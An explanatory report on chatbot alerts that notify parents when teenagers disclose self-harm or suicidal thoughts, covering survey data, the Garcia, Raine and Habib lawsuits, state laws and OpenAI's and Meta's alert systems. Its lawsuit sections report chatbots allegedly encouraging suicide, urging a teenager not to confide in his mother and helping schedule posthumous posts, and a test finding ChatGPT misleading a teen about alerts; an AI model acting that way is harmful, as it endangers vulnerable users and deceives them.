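# Chatbots notifying parents about teenagers' self-harm disclosures

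## What teenagers tell chatbots, and what a parent alert is

Some AI chatbots now notify a parent when a teenager's messages suggest a risk of self-harm or suicide. OpenAI introduced these alerts for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after two parents sued the company over their son's death, and Meta followed in July 2026. Doctors, therapists and school counselors have long followed a similar practice, promising young people privacy except when a life may be in danger. But a chatbot company's staff have never met the teenager and usually know nothing about the parent, and software screens the messages first.

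### Terms

Disclosure here means a teenager telling someone, or a chatbot, about their own self-harm or suicidal thoughts. An example is a 15-year-old typing "I've been hurting myself again" to a chatbot, but many disclosures are less direct. *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure*, an interview study, distinguishes between teenagers who tell someone directly, those who hint, and those who conceal the injury. One participant neither hid nor mentioned the injury and "just waited for someone to notice."

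Self-harm is deliberately injuring oneself, with or without wanting to die. Researchers call it nonsuicidal self-injury when the person has no wish to die, as when a girl hurts herself for relief after a bad day. This kind is more common than self-harm with suicidal intent, and it still matters for suicide prevention. Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* that it is associated with a higher risk of suicide attempts and that most adolescents who self-injure get no formal treatment.

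Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to a formed plan. Clinicians often divide it into passive and active ideation, as *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) does. Passive ideation is wanting to die without a specific plan or an intention to act, and active ideation includes the plan or the intention. "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" expresses passive ideation, while a student who has chosen a day to end her life has active ideation.

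Confidentiality is a promise to keep what a person says private, as when a school nurse answers a student's question about contraception and tells nobody. Limited confidentiality is the same promise with stated exceptions, as when a therapist tells a new patient that she will keep their talks private unless she believes he may seriously hurt himself. For minors, the exceptions usually involve telling a parent. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) reports that ethical guidelines require mental health providers to inform a parent when an adolescent's behavior may lead to a harmful outcome, though providers differ widely over what counts as one.

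### How many young people take distress to chatbots

About as many young Americans have asked a chatbot for mental health advice as receive professional counseling. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey conducted in November 2025. Of the 1,727 young people invited from a nationally representative US panel, 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 responded. After weighting, 19.2 percent, or about 8.2 million young people, had at some point asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar share, 19.8 percent, receive counseling from a mental health professional, although asking ChatGPT a single question is hardly equivalent to a course of therapy. Of those who had asked a chatbot for advice, 42.8 percent did so at least monthly and 5.8 percent daily or almost daily.

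Of the users, 63.3 percent had told no one that they used a chatbot in this way, 28.0 percent had told a friend, and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult. That last category includes parents, teachers and physicians, so at most 16.4 percent had told a parent. (In the paper's title, "disclosure" means telling someone about the chatbot use, not disclosing self-harm.) The paper's regression analysis includes only 184 users, 106 of them under 18, so the 63.3 percent has a sampling error of roughly seven points either way, and somewhat more after weighting.

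An earlier survey by much the same team, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), put use at 13.1 percent. The research organization RAND announced the newer results in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which describes the increase since the earlier survey as more than 40 percent in a year. The interval was closer to nine months, because the first survey ran in February and March 2025. The second survey also added stress to the list of feelings and Character.AI and Meta AI to the list of example chatbots, and both additions could have led a few more people to answer yes.

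The growth seems to have come mostly from minors, the group that parent alerts cover. Use among people aged 18 to 21 rose slightly, from 22.2 percent to 24.1 percent. Those figures and each survey's age mix suggest that use among 12-to-17-year-olds roughly doubled, from about 8 percent to about 16 percent (some 4 million people). This estimate is rough because only 147 respondents in the first survey were 18 or older.

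None of this measures disclosure of self-harm. The 2026 survey had six questions on the subject, and they covered:

- whether the respondent had ever used a chatbot
- whether they had asked one for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed
- how often they did so
- how helpful the advice was
- whether they had told anyone
- whether they had talked to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months

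That list does not include self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A 13-year-old who asked how to calm down before a math test and one who described a suicide plan both count as users, and there is no way to tell them apart in the survey results.

Other research does little to fill the gap. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature for Crisis Text Line, a US service that counsels people by text message, in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots. Researchers had mostly sent chatbots messages they wrote themselves and graded the replies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, another review, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If that figure is roughly right, self-harm comes up fairly often in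 these chats. But the figure is based on what teenagers remembered chatbots writing, and it doesn't show how many of those teenagers had disclosed anything first.

### Suicidal thoughts, and who hears about them

The number of teenagers with something to disclose is better known. Every two years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, surveys a nationally representative sample of high school students. The table gives the percentages from the CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026).

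| Share of US high school students who, in the past year | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered attempting suicide | 18% | 22% | 20% | 14% |
| Made a suicide plan | 15% | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Attempted suicide | 9% | 10% | 9% | 6% |

Girls reported all three more often than boys. In 2025, 18 percent of girls and 11 percent of boys had seriously considered suicide. The drop since 2023 is statistically significant for each row, but the CDC finds no significant trend over the full ten years because the rates rose and then fell. Much of the writing on chatbots, including the 2026 survey paper by McBain's team, still cites the 2023 figure of about one in five instead of the current one in seven.

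Wise (2026), in *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*, reported critics' warnings that the CDC had left out key data. The full report, *Youth Health in Focus* (CDC, 2026), includes only some of the differences between demographic groups. A separate federal survey, described in the Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health*, supports the reported fall. It found that fewer people aged 12 to 25 had suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in 2025 than in 2021.

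It is harder to establish how many of these teenagers tell anyone, because a study that requires a parent's consent will miss many who are hiding something from their parents. Spears, Shin and Cha avoided this problem by recruiting through Instagram in 2021 and obtaining a waiver of parental consent. Their 154 participants, aged 13 to 17, had all had suicidal thoughts. Among family and peers, 27.9 percent had told no one, while the other 72.1 percent had told at least one person and kept it from at least one other.

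That first figure is a little high for suicidal teenagers in general, because Spears and colleagues excluded 30 participants who had told everyone in their lives. Including them lowers the share who had told no one to about 23 percent. However, the study's advertisement mentioned suicidal thoughts openly, so teenagers who avoid the subject probably scrolled past it, which would make the estimate too low. The sample was also small, and mostly white and female.

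Teenagers who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts reported having them more often than those who had told somebody, and they felt closer to the person they most often confided in about other things. When participants named the closest confidant they had not told about their suicidal thoughts, 34.4 percent named a parent, 35.1 percent another relative, 26.0 percent a friend and 4.5 percent a romantic partner. So even a parent who has a good relationship with their teenager may not know about the suicidal thoughts.

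*Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* reports that roughly 35 to 43 percent of young people with a history of self-injurious thoughts or behavior say they have never told a parent or guardian. The range draws on the survey by Fox and colleagues, who recruited more than 1,000 teenagers with such a history, all of whom had also had mental health treatment. Parents often arrange that treatment, so teenagers who have had none may well be less likely to have told a parent. The teenagers in the survey had told friends more often than anyone else.

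Estimates from other samples vary widely. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, interviewed 100 adolescents in a crisis unit and found that 75 percent of those with suicidal ideation had told someone. They cite an earlier finding that about half of parents did not know of their child's suicidal thoughts, and several studies, some from outside the United States, in which only about one in ten teenagers who self-harmed or had suicidal thoughts had told a parent. They also cite a scoping review that found parents were the most common confidants for suicidal ideation. The studies differ in country, setting and what they count as self-harm, which probably explains much of the variation.

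In a high school of 1,000 students, about 140 will have seriously considered suicide in the past year. If the range of 35 to 43 percent holds for them, roughly 50 to 60 have never told a parent. An alert could inform the parents of those who confide in a chatbot instead, but no study has yet shown how many do.

### What a parent alert is

A parent alert is a message from a chatbot company telling a parent that a teenager's chats suggest a risk of self-harm or suicide. The teenager's account must be linked to a parent's, because otherwise the company does not know whom to contact. As the teenager writes, a classifier, a program that sorts messages by whether they suggest a risk, checks the conversation. If it flags something, the company may have a person review the exchange before it notifies the parent by email, text message or a notice in an app. The company may send an alert about a teenager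 who is not at risk (a false alarm) or fail to send one about a teenager who is (a missed case). Even a correct alert reduces the teenager's privacy. McBain and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of chatbot advice partly to its "perceived privacy," but a teenager with a linked account has limited confidentiality at most, whether or not anyone has explained this to them.

A company that builds such a system has to decide, in roughly this order:

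1. Whether to tell a parent at all, given that some parents will help and some may make matters worse.
2. Which messages should trigger an alert, and how many false alarms to accept in order to reduce missed cases.
3. Whom to tell, how much of the conversation to reveal, and what the teenager should hear first.
4. What to ask of the parent after the alert arrives, and what help to send with it.
5. How to limit deterrence, which here means teenagers' disclosing less because a parent might find out.
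6. Whether to offer minors open-ended chat, that is, free conversation with a chatbot, in the first place.

### Chronology

- **August 2025:** The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT, including parent alerts for linked accounts.
- **October 2025:** California enacts a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal ideation.
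- **November 2025:** Character.AI, a service for conversing with invented characters, ends open-ended chat for users under 18.
- **July 2026:** Meta introduces parent alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI.

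## What the lawsuits and the law ask of chatbot companies

In the two best-known lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers' suicides, each family complained that the company had told no adult what the teenager was writing. One case was settled and the other is pending, so neither court has ruled on whether the company should have told anyone.

Both suits include a "failure to warn" claim. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must warn customers about dangers it knows of, as a medicine label does. The claim is mostly about warning all customers of a product's dangers, rather than alerting parents to what their own teenager wrote. A company could put prominent warnings on its website and still never tell a parent that their daughter had written about killing herself.

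### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the service, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders.

Sewell's parents saw a rapid change in him that they could not explain, as Garcia recalls in ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*, and he found ways around their screen time limits. They did not know that he had told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. According to the complaint, the chatbot asked whether he had a plan, a question clinicians use to judge how serious the danger is. He replied that he was considering something but had not worked out the details. One of the chatbot's replies allegedly encouraged him, while another told him not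 to consider suicide.

Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the platform had no mechanism to protect her son or "notify an adult." Her lawyers repeatedly made the same point in court, according to *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). They used it as evidence that the company had designed the app carelessly, not as a separate legal claim. Tech Justice Law, an organization representing the family, lists claims including wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The failure-to-warn claim concerned the app's general dangers, which Garcia said the company should have explained to minors and their parents.

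The defendants replied that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce. In May 2025, the Free Speech Center reported, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, although she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway also treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas expressed in it, and found that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling only allowed the case to continue.

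Conway's distinction probably helps families who complain about missing alerts. An app's ability to contact a parent is a feature, so a court could rule on it without deciding whether a chatbot's words count as speech. However, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury considered the issue. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

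### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC completed in October 2025, gives an unusually detailed account of what a company's software may record about a suicidal teenager.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late fall. The Raines allege that it later gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. Meanwhile, according to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software was scoring each message for self-harm content:

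- It flagged 377 of Adam's messages.
- Of these, 181 scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 scored above 90 percent.
- The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

If these figures are right, OpenAI could have told Adam's parents months before he died. Slightly more than half of the flagged messages scored 50 percent or lower, so sending an alert for every flag would often have meant acting on a weak signal. But even if OpenAI had counted only scores above 90 percent, it would have had 23 occasions to act. The software also missed a real risk when it gave a score of 0 percent to a photograph of his preparations that Adam uploaded hours before his death.

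These figures come from one side and describe a case whose outcome is already known. They do not show how many teenagers who were in no danger had messages with equally high scores. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the excerpts in the original complaint are selective and need more context.

The Raines say they learned of ChatGPT's role only when they searched Adam's devices after his death. They may have had some idea that he was struggling, because he described to ChatGPT a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. A few minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it out. If the excerpts represent the conversation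 fairly, an alert at that moment would have told his parents something he was already thinking of letting them discover.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that:

- ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death.
- It directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
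- He had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used it.
- He told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and that they had ignored him.

OpenAI could use the last point to argue that alerting the family would have changed nothing, but it is weak evidence for that. A teenager can feel that he has made a cry for help when his parents have noticed only a bad mood, and an alert that mentions suicide is much harder to misread.

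OpenAI also argues, according to Gizmodo, that Adam broke its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission and for purposes related to self-harm. The permission rule relied on teenagers to involve their parents. OpenAI had no meaningful way to check users' ages, according to the complaint, so it could hardly have known whether a minor had followed the rule.

The complaint makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death and what Adam suffered before he died. As in Garcia's case, the failure-to-warn claims concern general dangers, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot. The lawyers raise the lack of notice to his parents under defective design. They write that despite the 377 flags, no safety device ended the conversations, notified his parents or required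 ChatGPT to direct him to human help.

The Raines are asking the court to order OpenAI to "create mandatory reporting to parents when minor users express suicidal ideation." Taken literally, that includes passive ideation, so a single message about wishing not to wake up would trigger a report. The proposed wording does not require a person to review the message first, and it makes no exception for a teenager whose parent is violent.

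To support their unfair competition claim, the lawyers cite a California statute on counseling for minors. They say it requires a parent's involvement with limited exceptions, and they argue that ChatGPT bypassed this protection. But the statute gives professionals more discretion than this suggests. Minors aged 12 or over can consent to counseling if they are mature enough, and the professional may decide, after consulting the minor, that involving the parents would be inappropriate. The statute therefore offers some support for involving parents, but little for notifying them automatically.

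The complaint also states that OpenAI's new parental controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm or suicide. Claims Journal contradicts this, reporting that OpenAI alerts parents if it determines that a teenager may be in distress. The lawyers have a stronger objection, which is that the controls are optional and parents must find them and turn them on.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

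Raine is now part of a much larger group of cases. California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, ordered lawsuits against OpenAI from several counties to proceed together in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), names Raine and Lacey, a suit over the death of a 17-year-old. Many of the other cases concern adults.

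The group has grown quickly. It included about two dozen suits in July 2026, when the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December, the group had 33 suits.

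A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The answer affects how a family could use the lack of an alert:

- **If ChatGPT is a product,** the family can argue that it was defective without proving that OpenAI was careless. California courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Few people in 2024 would have expected a homework tool to contact parents, so the second test looks more promising. A court applying it would have to weigh the lives that alerts might save against false alarms and lost privacy.
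- **If it is a service,** the family must show negligence. They would first have to persuade the court that OpenAI owed the teenager a duty of care, and then that a reasonable company would have told a parent.

### The Habib complaint

In the most recent of these cases to attract wide attention, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. Mathias had died by suicide that April. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

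Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork and questions about faith. His father, Charbel Habib, says in Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the family was "not worried" about it. According to the lawsuit, Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March 2026 and asked whether he should kill himself. On April 22 he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped.

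So there were about four weeks in which someone could have warned his parents. Before that, a classifier might have found little to flag. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib said that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Those words are as common in philosophy essays as in conversations with teenagers in danger.

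The Habibs reportedly complain that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Accounts of the suit do not describe a claim that OpenAI should have told Mathias's parents, even though OpenAI had introduced parent alerts seven months before he died. Those alerts require a linked account, and a family that sees nothing to worry about has little reason to set one up.

### The state attorneys general

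In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned 11 chatbot companies in an open letter that they would "answer for it" if their products harmed children, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. The eight states coordinated and share lawyers, but each filed in its own courts.

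The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits emphasize, to varying degrees, what the company told parents and the risks to children. The examples of harm include the chatbot encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. The states also object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The Florida Attorney General similarly alleges that ChatGPT collects minors' data "with no parental oversight."

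All this concerns what parents should have known about ChatGPT before letting a child use it. A state can win such a case by proving that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive, without showing that it should have contacted any particular family. The suits could still affect parent alerts indirectly, because a company that advertises alerts as a protection for teenagers may face the same kind of claim if the alerts often fail to arrive.

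### The duty to warn, and whether it extends to chatbots

People who think chatbot companies should have to tell someone often cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley campus that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. He killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the intended victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

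*Tarasoff* applies to psychotherapists in California. Many other states have adopted some version of it, though some permit therapists to give a warning without requiring it. *Tarasoff* does not bind chatbot companies, and it does not cover suicide, where the patient and the person in danger are the same. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them, but a California appeals court declined to extend *Tarasoff* that far. A therapist must still take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, and for a minor this may well include telling a parent. But that duty comes from professional standards and the care of a particular patient.

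Families have a closer precedent in a school case, *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Two counselors in Maryland had heard from other students that a 13-year-old girl was talking about killing herself. She denied it when they asked, and they did not tell her father. After her death, Maryland's highest court held that school counselors who know of a student's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent. The court considered the burden of a warning small compared with the risk of a child's death. However, it relied partly on the idea that a school temporarily takes a parent's place, which is hard to say of a chatbot company.

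The dispute over extending these duties is mostly about whether the company's relationship with a teenager is close enough. American law does not normally require people to rescue or warn others, and exceptions usually depend on a special relationship, such as a therapist's with a patient. The Raines' lawyers argue that ChatGPT acted as Adam's therapist in practice, and quote Altman's remark that teenagers use it "as a therapist, a life coach." If the complaint describes the flagged messages accurately, the company also had information that a therapist would have acted on.

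But a therapist has examined the patient, is trained to judge risk and can ask another question before calling anyone. A chatbot company has only a classifier's score and perhaps a reviewer's judgment, and it usually cannot reach a parent without a linked account. A company that feared being sued over every missed case would also have a strong reason to send alerts on slight evidence, since a false alarm that upset a family would do the company little harm. One dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* worried that patients would say less once they knew a therapist might repeat it.

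OpenAI's policy was once similar to the courts' position. In August 2025 the company said it flagged messages in which users threatened others but did not refer self-harm cases to the police. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company's reason was respect for users' privacy. The next month, OpenAI moved away from that position for teenagers with linked accounts by introducing parent alerts.

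OpenAI still denies having a legal duty to warn, even when the danger is to others. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case is closer to *Tarasoff* than a teenager's suicide is, because the danger was to other people. If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, families who rely on a similar duty will have a harder time.

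A company that voluntarily offers alerts may take on a legal duty by doing so. Under a long-standing rule of negligence law, someone who takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly if others relied on it. A mother who linked her son's account because OpenAI promised alerts, and who then watched him less closely, could argue that the company had to run the system with reasonable care. It is uncertain how courts would apply the rule to a classifier known to be imperfect.

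### Crisis protocols and notice to parents

Legislatures can settle questions that courts have left open. The laws and bills in the table differ on whom the company must contact.

| Law or bill | Date | What the company must do | Must it tell a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Keep a protocol for suicidal ideation and refer the user to crisis services | No |
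| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to crisis services | No |
| CHAT Act (US Senate) | Introduced September 2025 | Link a minor's account to a parent's and obtain the parent's consent | Yes, immediately |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Introduced October 2025 | Verify ages and keep minors off AI companions | No |

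SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. An operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal ideation, the protocol must include a "notification" that refers the user to a service such as a crisis line. The notification this law requires therefore goes to the teenager. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the minor every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take measures against sexually explicit content.

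People injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family could therefore sue under it over a missing protocol, but not over a missing parent alert. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports will provide some evidence of how often people disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots, but the law does not require a separate count of minors.

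A referral requirement does little to inform parents. In its defense in the Raine case, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If that is right, the company could have repeatedly met a requirement like California's while his parents knew nothing of what he had written. A referral does reach the teenager at once, works without a linked account and does not depend on having a supportive parent, but the teenager has to act on it.

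The CHAT Act would remove that choice. As introduced, it would require companies to immediately inform the parent of "any interaction involving suicidal ideation," which is about as broad as the order the Raines want. A company following it literally would have to alert the parents of a student who asked for help with an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. The GUARD Act would avoid the problem by barring minors from AI companions, but the company would take a 15-year-old who got past the age check for an adult and would not alert a parent.

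## How the alerts at OpenAI and Meta work

Neither California's law nor New York's requires a company to tell parents about suicidal ideation, so OpenAI and Meta designed their parent alerts largely as they chose. The two systems follow mostly the same steps and differ mainly in how strong the signs of risk must be before the company contacts a parent.

### From a ChatGPT message to an alert

To link accounts, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation from ChatGPT's settings and the other accepts it. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from mid-2026, a parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. If the parents live apart, the one who isn't linked depends on the other to pass on any alerts. Linking turns the alerts on by default. It also lets the parent control some settings, such as the hours when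 ChatGPT is available, but the parent cannot read the teenager's chats.

Once the accounts are linked, software looks for messages that suggest a serious self-harm concern. A small team of reviewers, whom OpenAI describes as specially trained, then decides whether there are signs of "acute distress." The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* points out that OpenAI did not specify who these reviewers were when it introduced the alerts. It is unclear whether they have clinical training or just a checklist. During the review, a stranger at the company may read an exchange that the parent is not allowed to see.

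OpenAI wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, and that it considered this better than staying silent. Even so, "acute distress" sounds like a fairly high threshold, and a teenager who calmly mentions wishing not to wake up might not meet it.

If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert includes links to crisis lines and other resources, but not the conversation. At launch, OpenAI expected alerts to arrive within hours of a flag and was trying to shorten the delay. Its target is now one hour. The company also said at launch that it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

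Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent.

### What OpenAI has added since September 2025

The alerts originally covered only self-harm and suicide. By mid-2026, OpenAI was also notifying parents when it banned a linked account for conversations related to acts of violence. A teenager whose messages trigger a self-harm alert, by contrast, can keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders in August 2026 and introduced them on September 10.

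The August announcement was part of a larger change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections and study tools. The company turns this version on automatically for users it believes are 13 to 17, whether or not a parent is involved. Parents receive alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's.

OpenAI has a separate, optional feature for adults called Trusted Contact. A user aged 18 or over (19 in Korea) can choose one person, such as a friend, a sister or a former teacher, whom OpenAI may notify about a serious safety concern involving suicide. A teenager's alert can go only to the linked parent or guardian, so a 16-year-old who trusts an aunt more than her father cannot choose the aunt unless the aunt is her guardian.

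Parent alerts end when OpenAI identifies the teenager as 18 or older. The company then removes the parental controls and notifies both the parent and the teenager. A student who turns 18 in the fall of her last year of high school therefore loses this protection while still living at home, unless she sets up Trusted Contact or accepts a new invitation from her parent.

### How quickly OpenAI's alerts arrive

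The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts and reported in October 2026 that they often failed to arrive. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families and had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls. The institute accepts money from industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full control over its results (Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026)).

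For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent account before starting to chat. They then played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. In one, the tester asked for a plan to end her life and said that nothing would change her mind. No parent account received an alert, within the hour or later.

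The institute did receive four alerts during a much longer set of tests, which ran for weeks on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

- **Before ChatGPT for Teens:** Testers sent 990 messages about 13 mental health conditions. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure.
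- **After ChatGPT for Teens:** Testers sent 450 messages on a new account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that topic.

OpenAI sent only four alerts, but many of the 792 messages did not warrant one. Many concerned conditions that OpenAI's alerts do not cover, and a hotline number is often appropriate when a call to a parent is not. A separate alert for each message would also be excessive. Still, testers continued to write about suicide and self-harm after the first alert, and OpenAI did not send another, so a parent who received it could not have known whether the danger had passed.

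The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on how much an account has discussed sensitive topics over time, not on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, the system would work badly for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then discloses suicidal thoughts one night. Most teenagers also use ChatGPT briefly. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that this is the average and that less than 2 percent of teenagers chat for over three hours at a stretch. A system that needed weeks of evidence would miss many short but serious conversations.

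OpenAI disputes the test. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and a spokesperson said that much of the testing may have ended before then. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. According to Geo News, the institute replied that none of the accounts produced a timely alert. However, it does not say how many accounts were in each group, or make clear whether the accounts linked for longer had reached three hours before the conversations began.

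Other factors could explain the difference between the new accounts and the old ones. The new accounts were free, while all four alerts came from paid accounts. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, so only about half of the new accounts tested the alerts for self-harm and suicide. The suicidal teenager also described an abusive father, which might have made a reviewer hesitate to contact the family, although OpenAI does not mention such an exception. The test is good evidence that explicit disclosures can go unreported on a newly linked account, but much weaker evidence about why this happens.

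Even if OpenAI is right about the three hours, the delay matters because a mother who links her son's account when she is worried about him tonight may reasonably assume that the alerts are already working. According to the institute, OpenAI only added the delay to a help article after the test.

An hour is also slow compared with some smaller services. The institute found that certain mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. ChatGPT has far more users, and a company that checks flagged chats by hand needs enough reviewers at all hours.

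The testers also noticed that ChatGPT was misleading about the alerts. On a 16-year-old's linked account with alerts turned on, it wrote that it would not contact the user's parents. This may be narrowly true, because OpenAI rather than the chatbot sends the alert, but few teenagers would understand it that way.

### Meta's search alerts, topic list and chat alerts

Meta had two ways of informing parents before it introduced alerts for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. All three require parental supervision, Meta's version of a linked account.

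Meta's first alert goes to the supervising parent when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Requiring several searches should exclude some teenagers who look up a term once out of curiosity. But a search term reveals less about a teenager than a sentence they write about themselves, and a student preparing a health class presentation might search several times in an afternoon.

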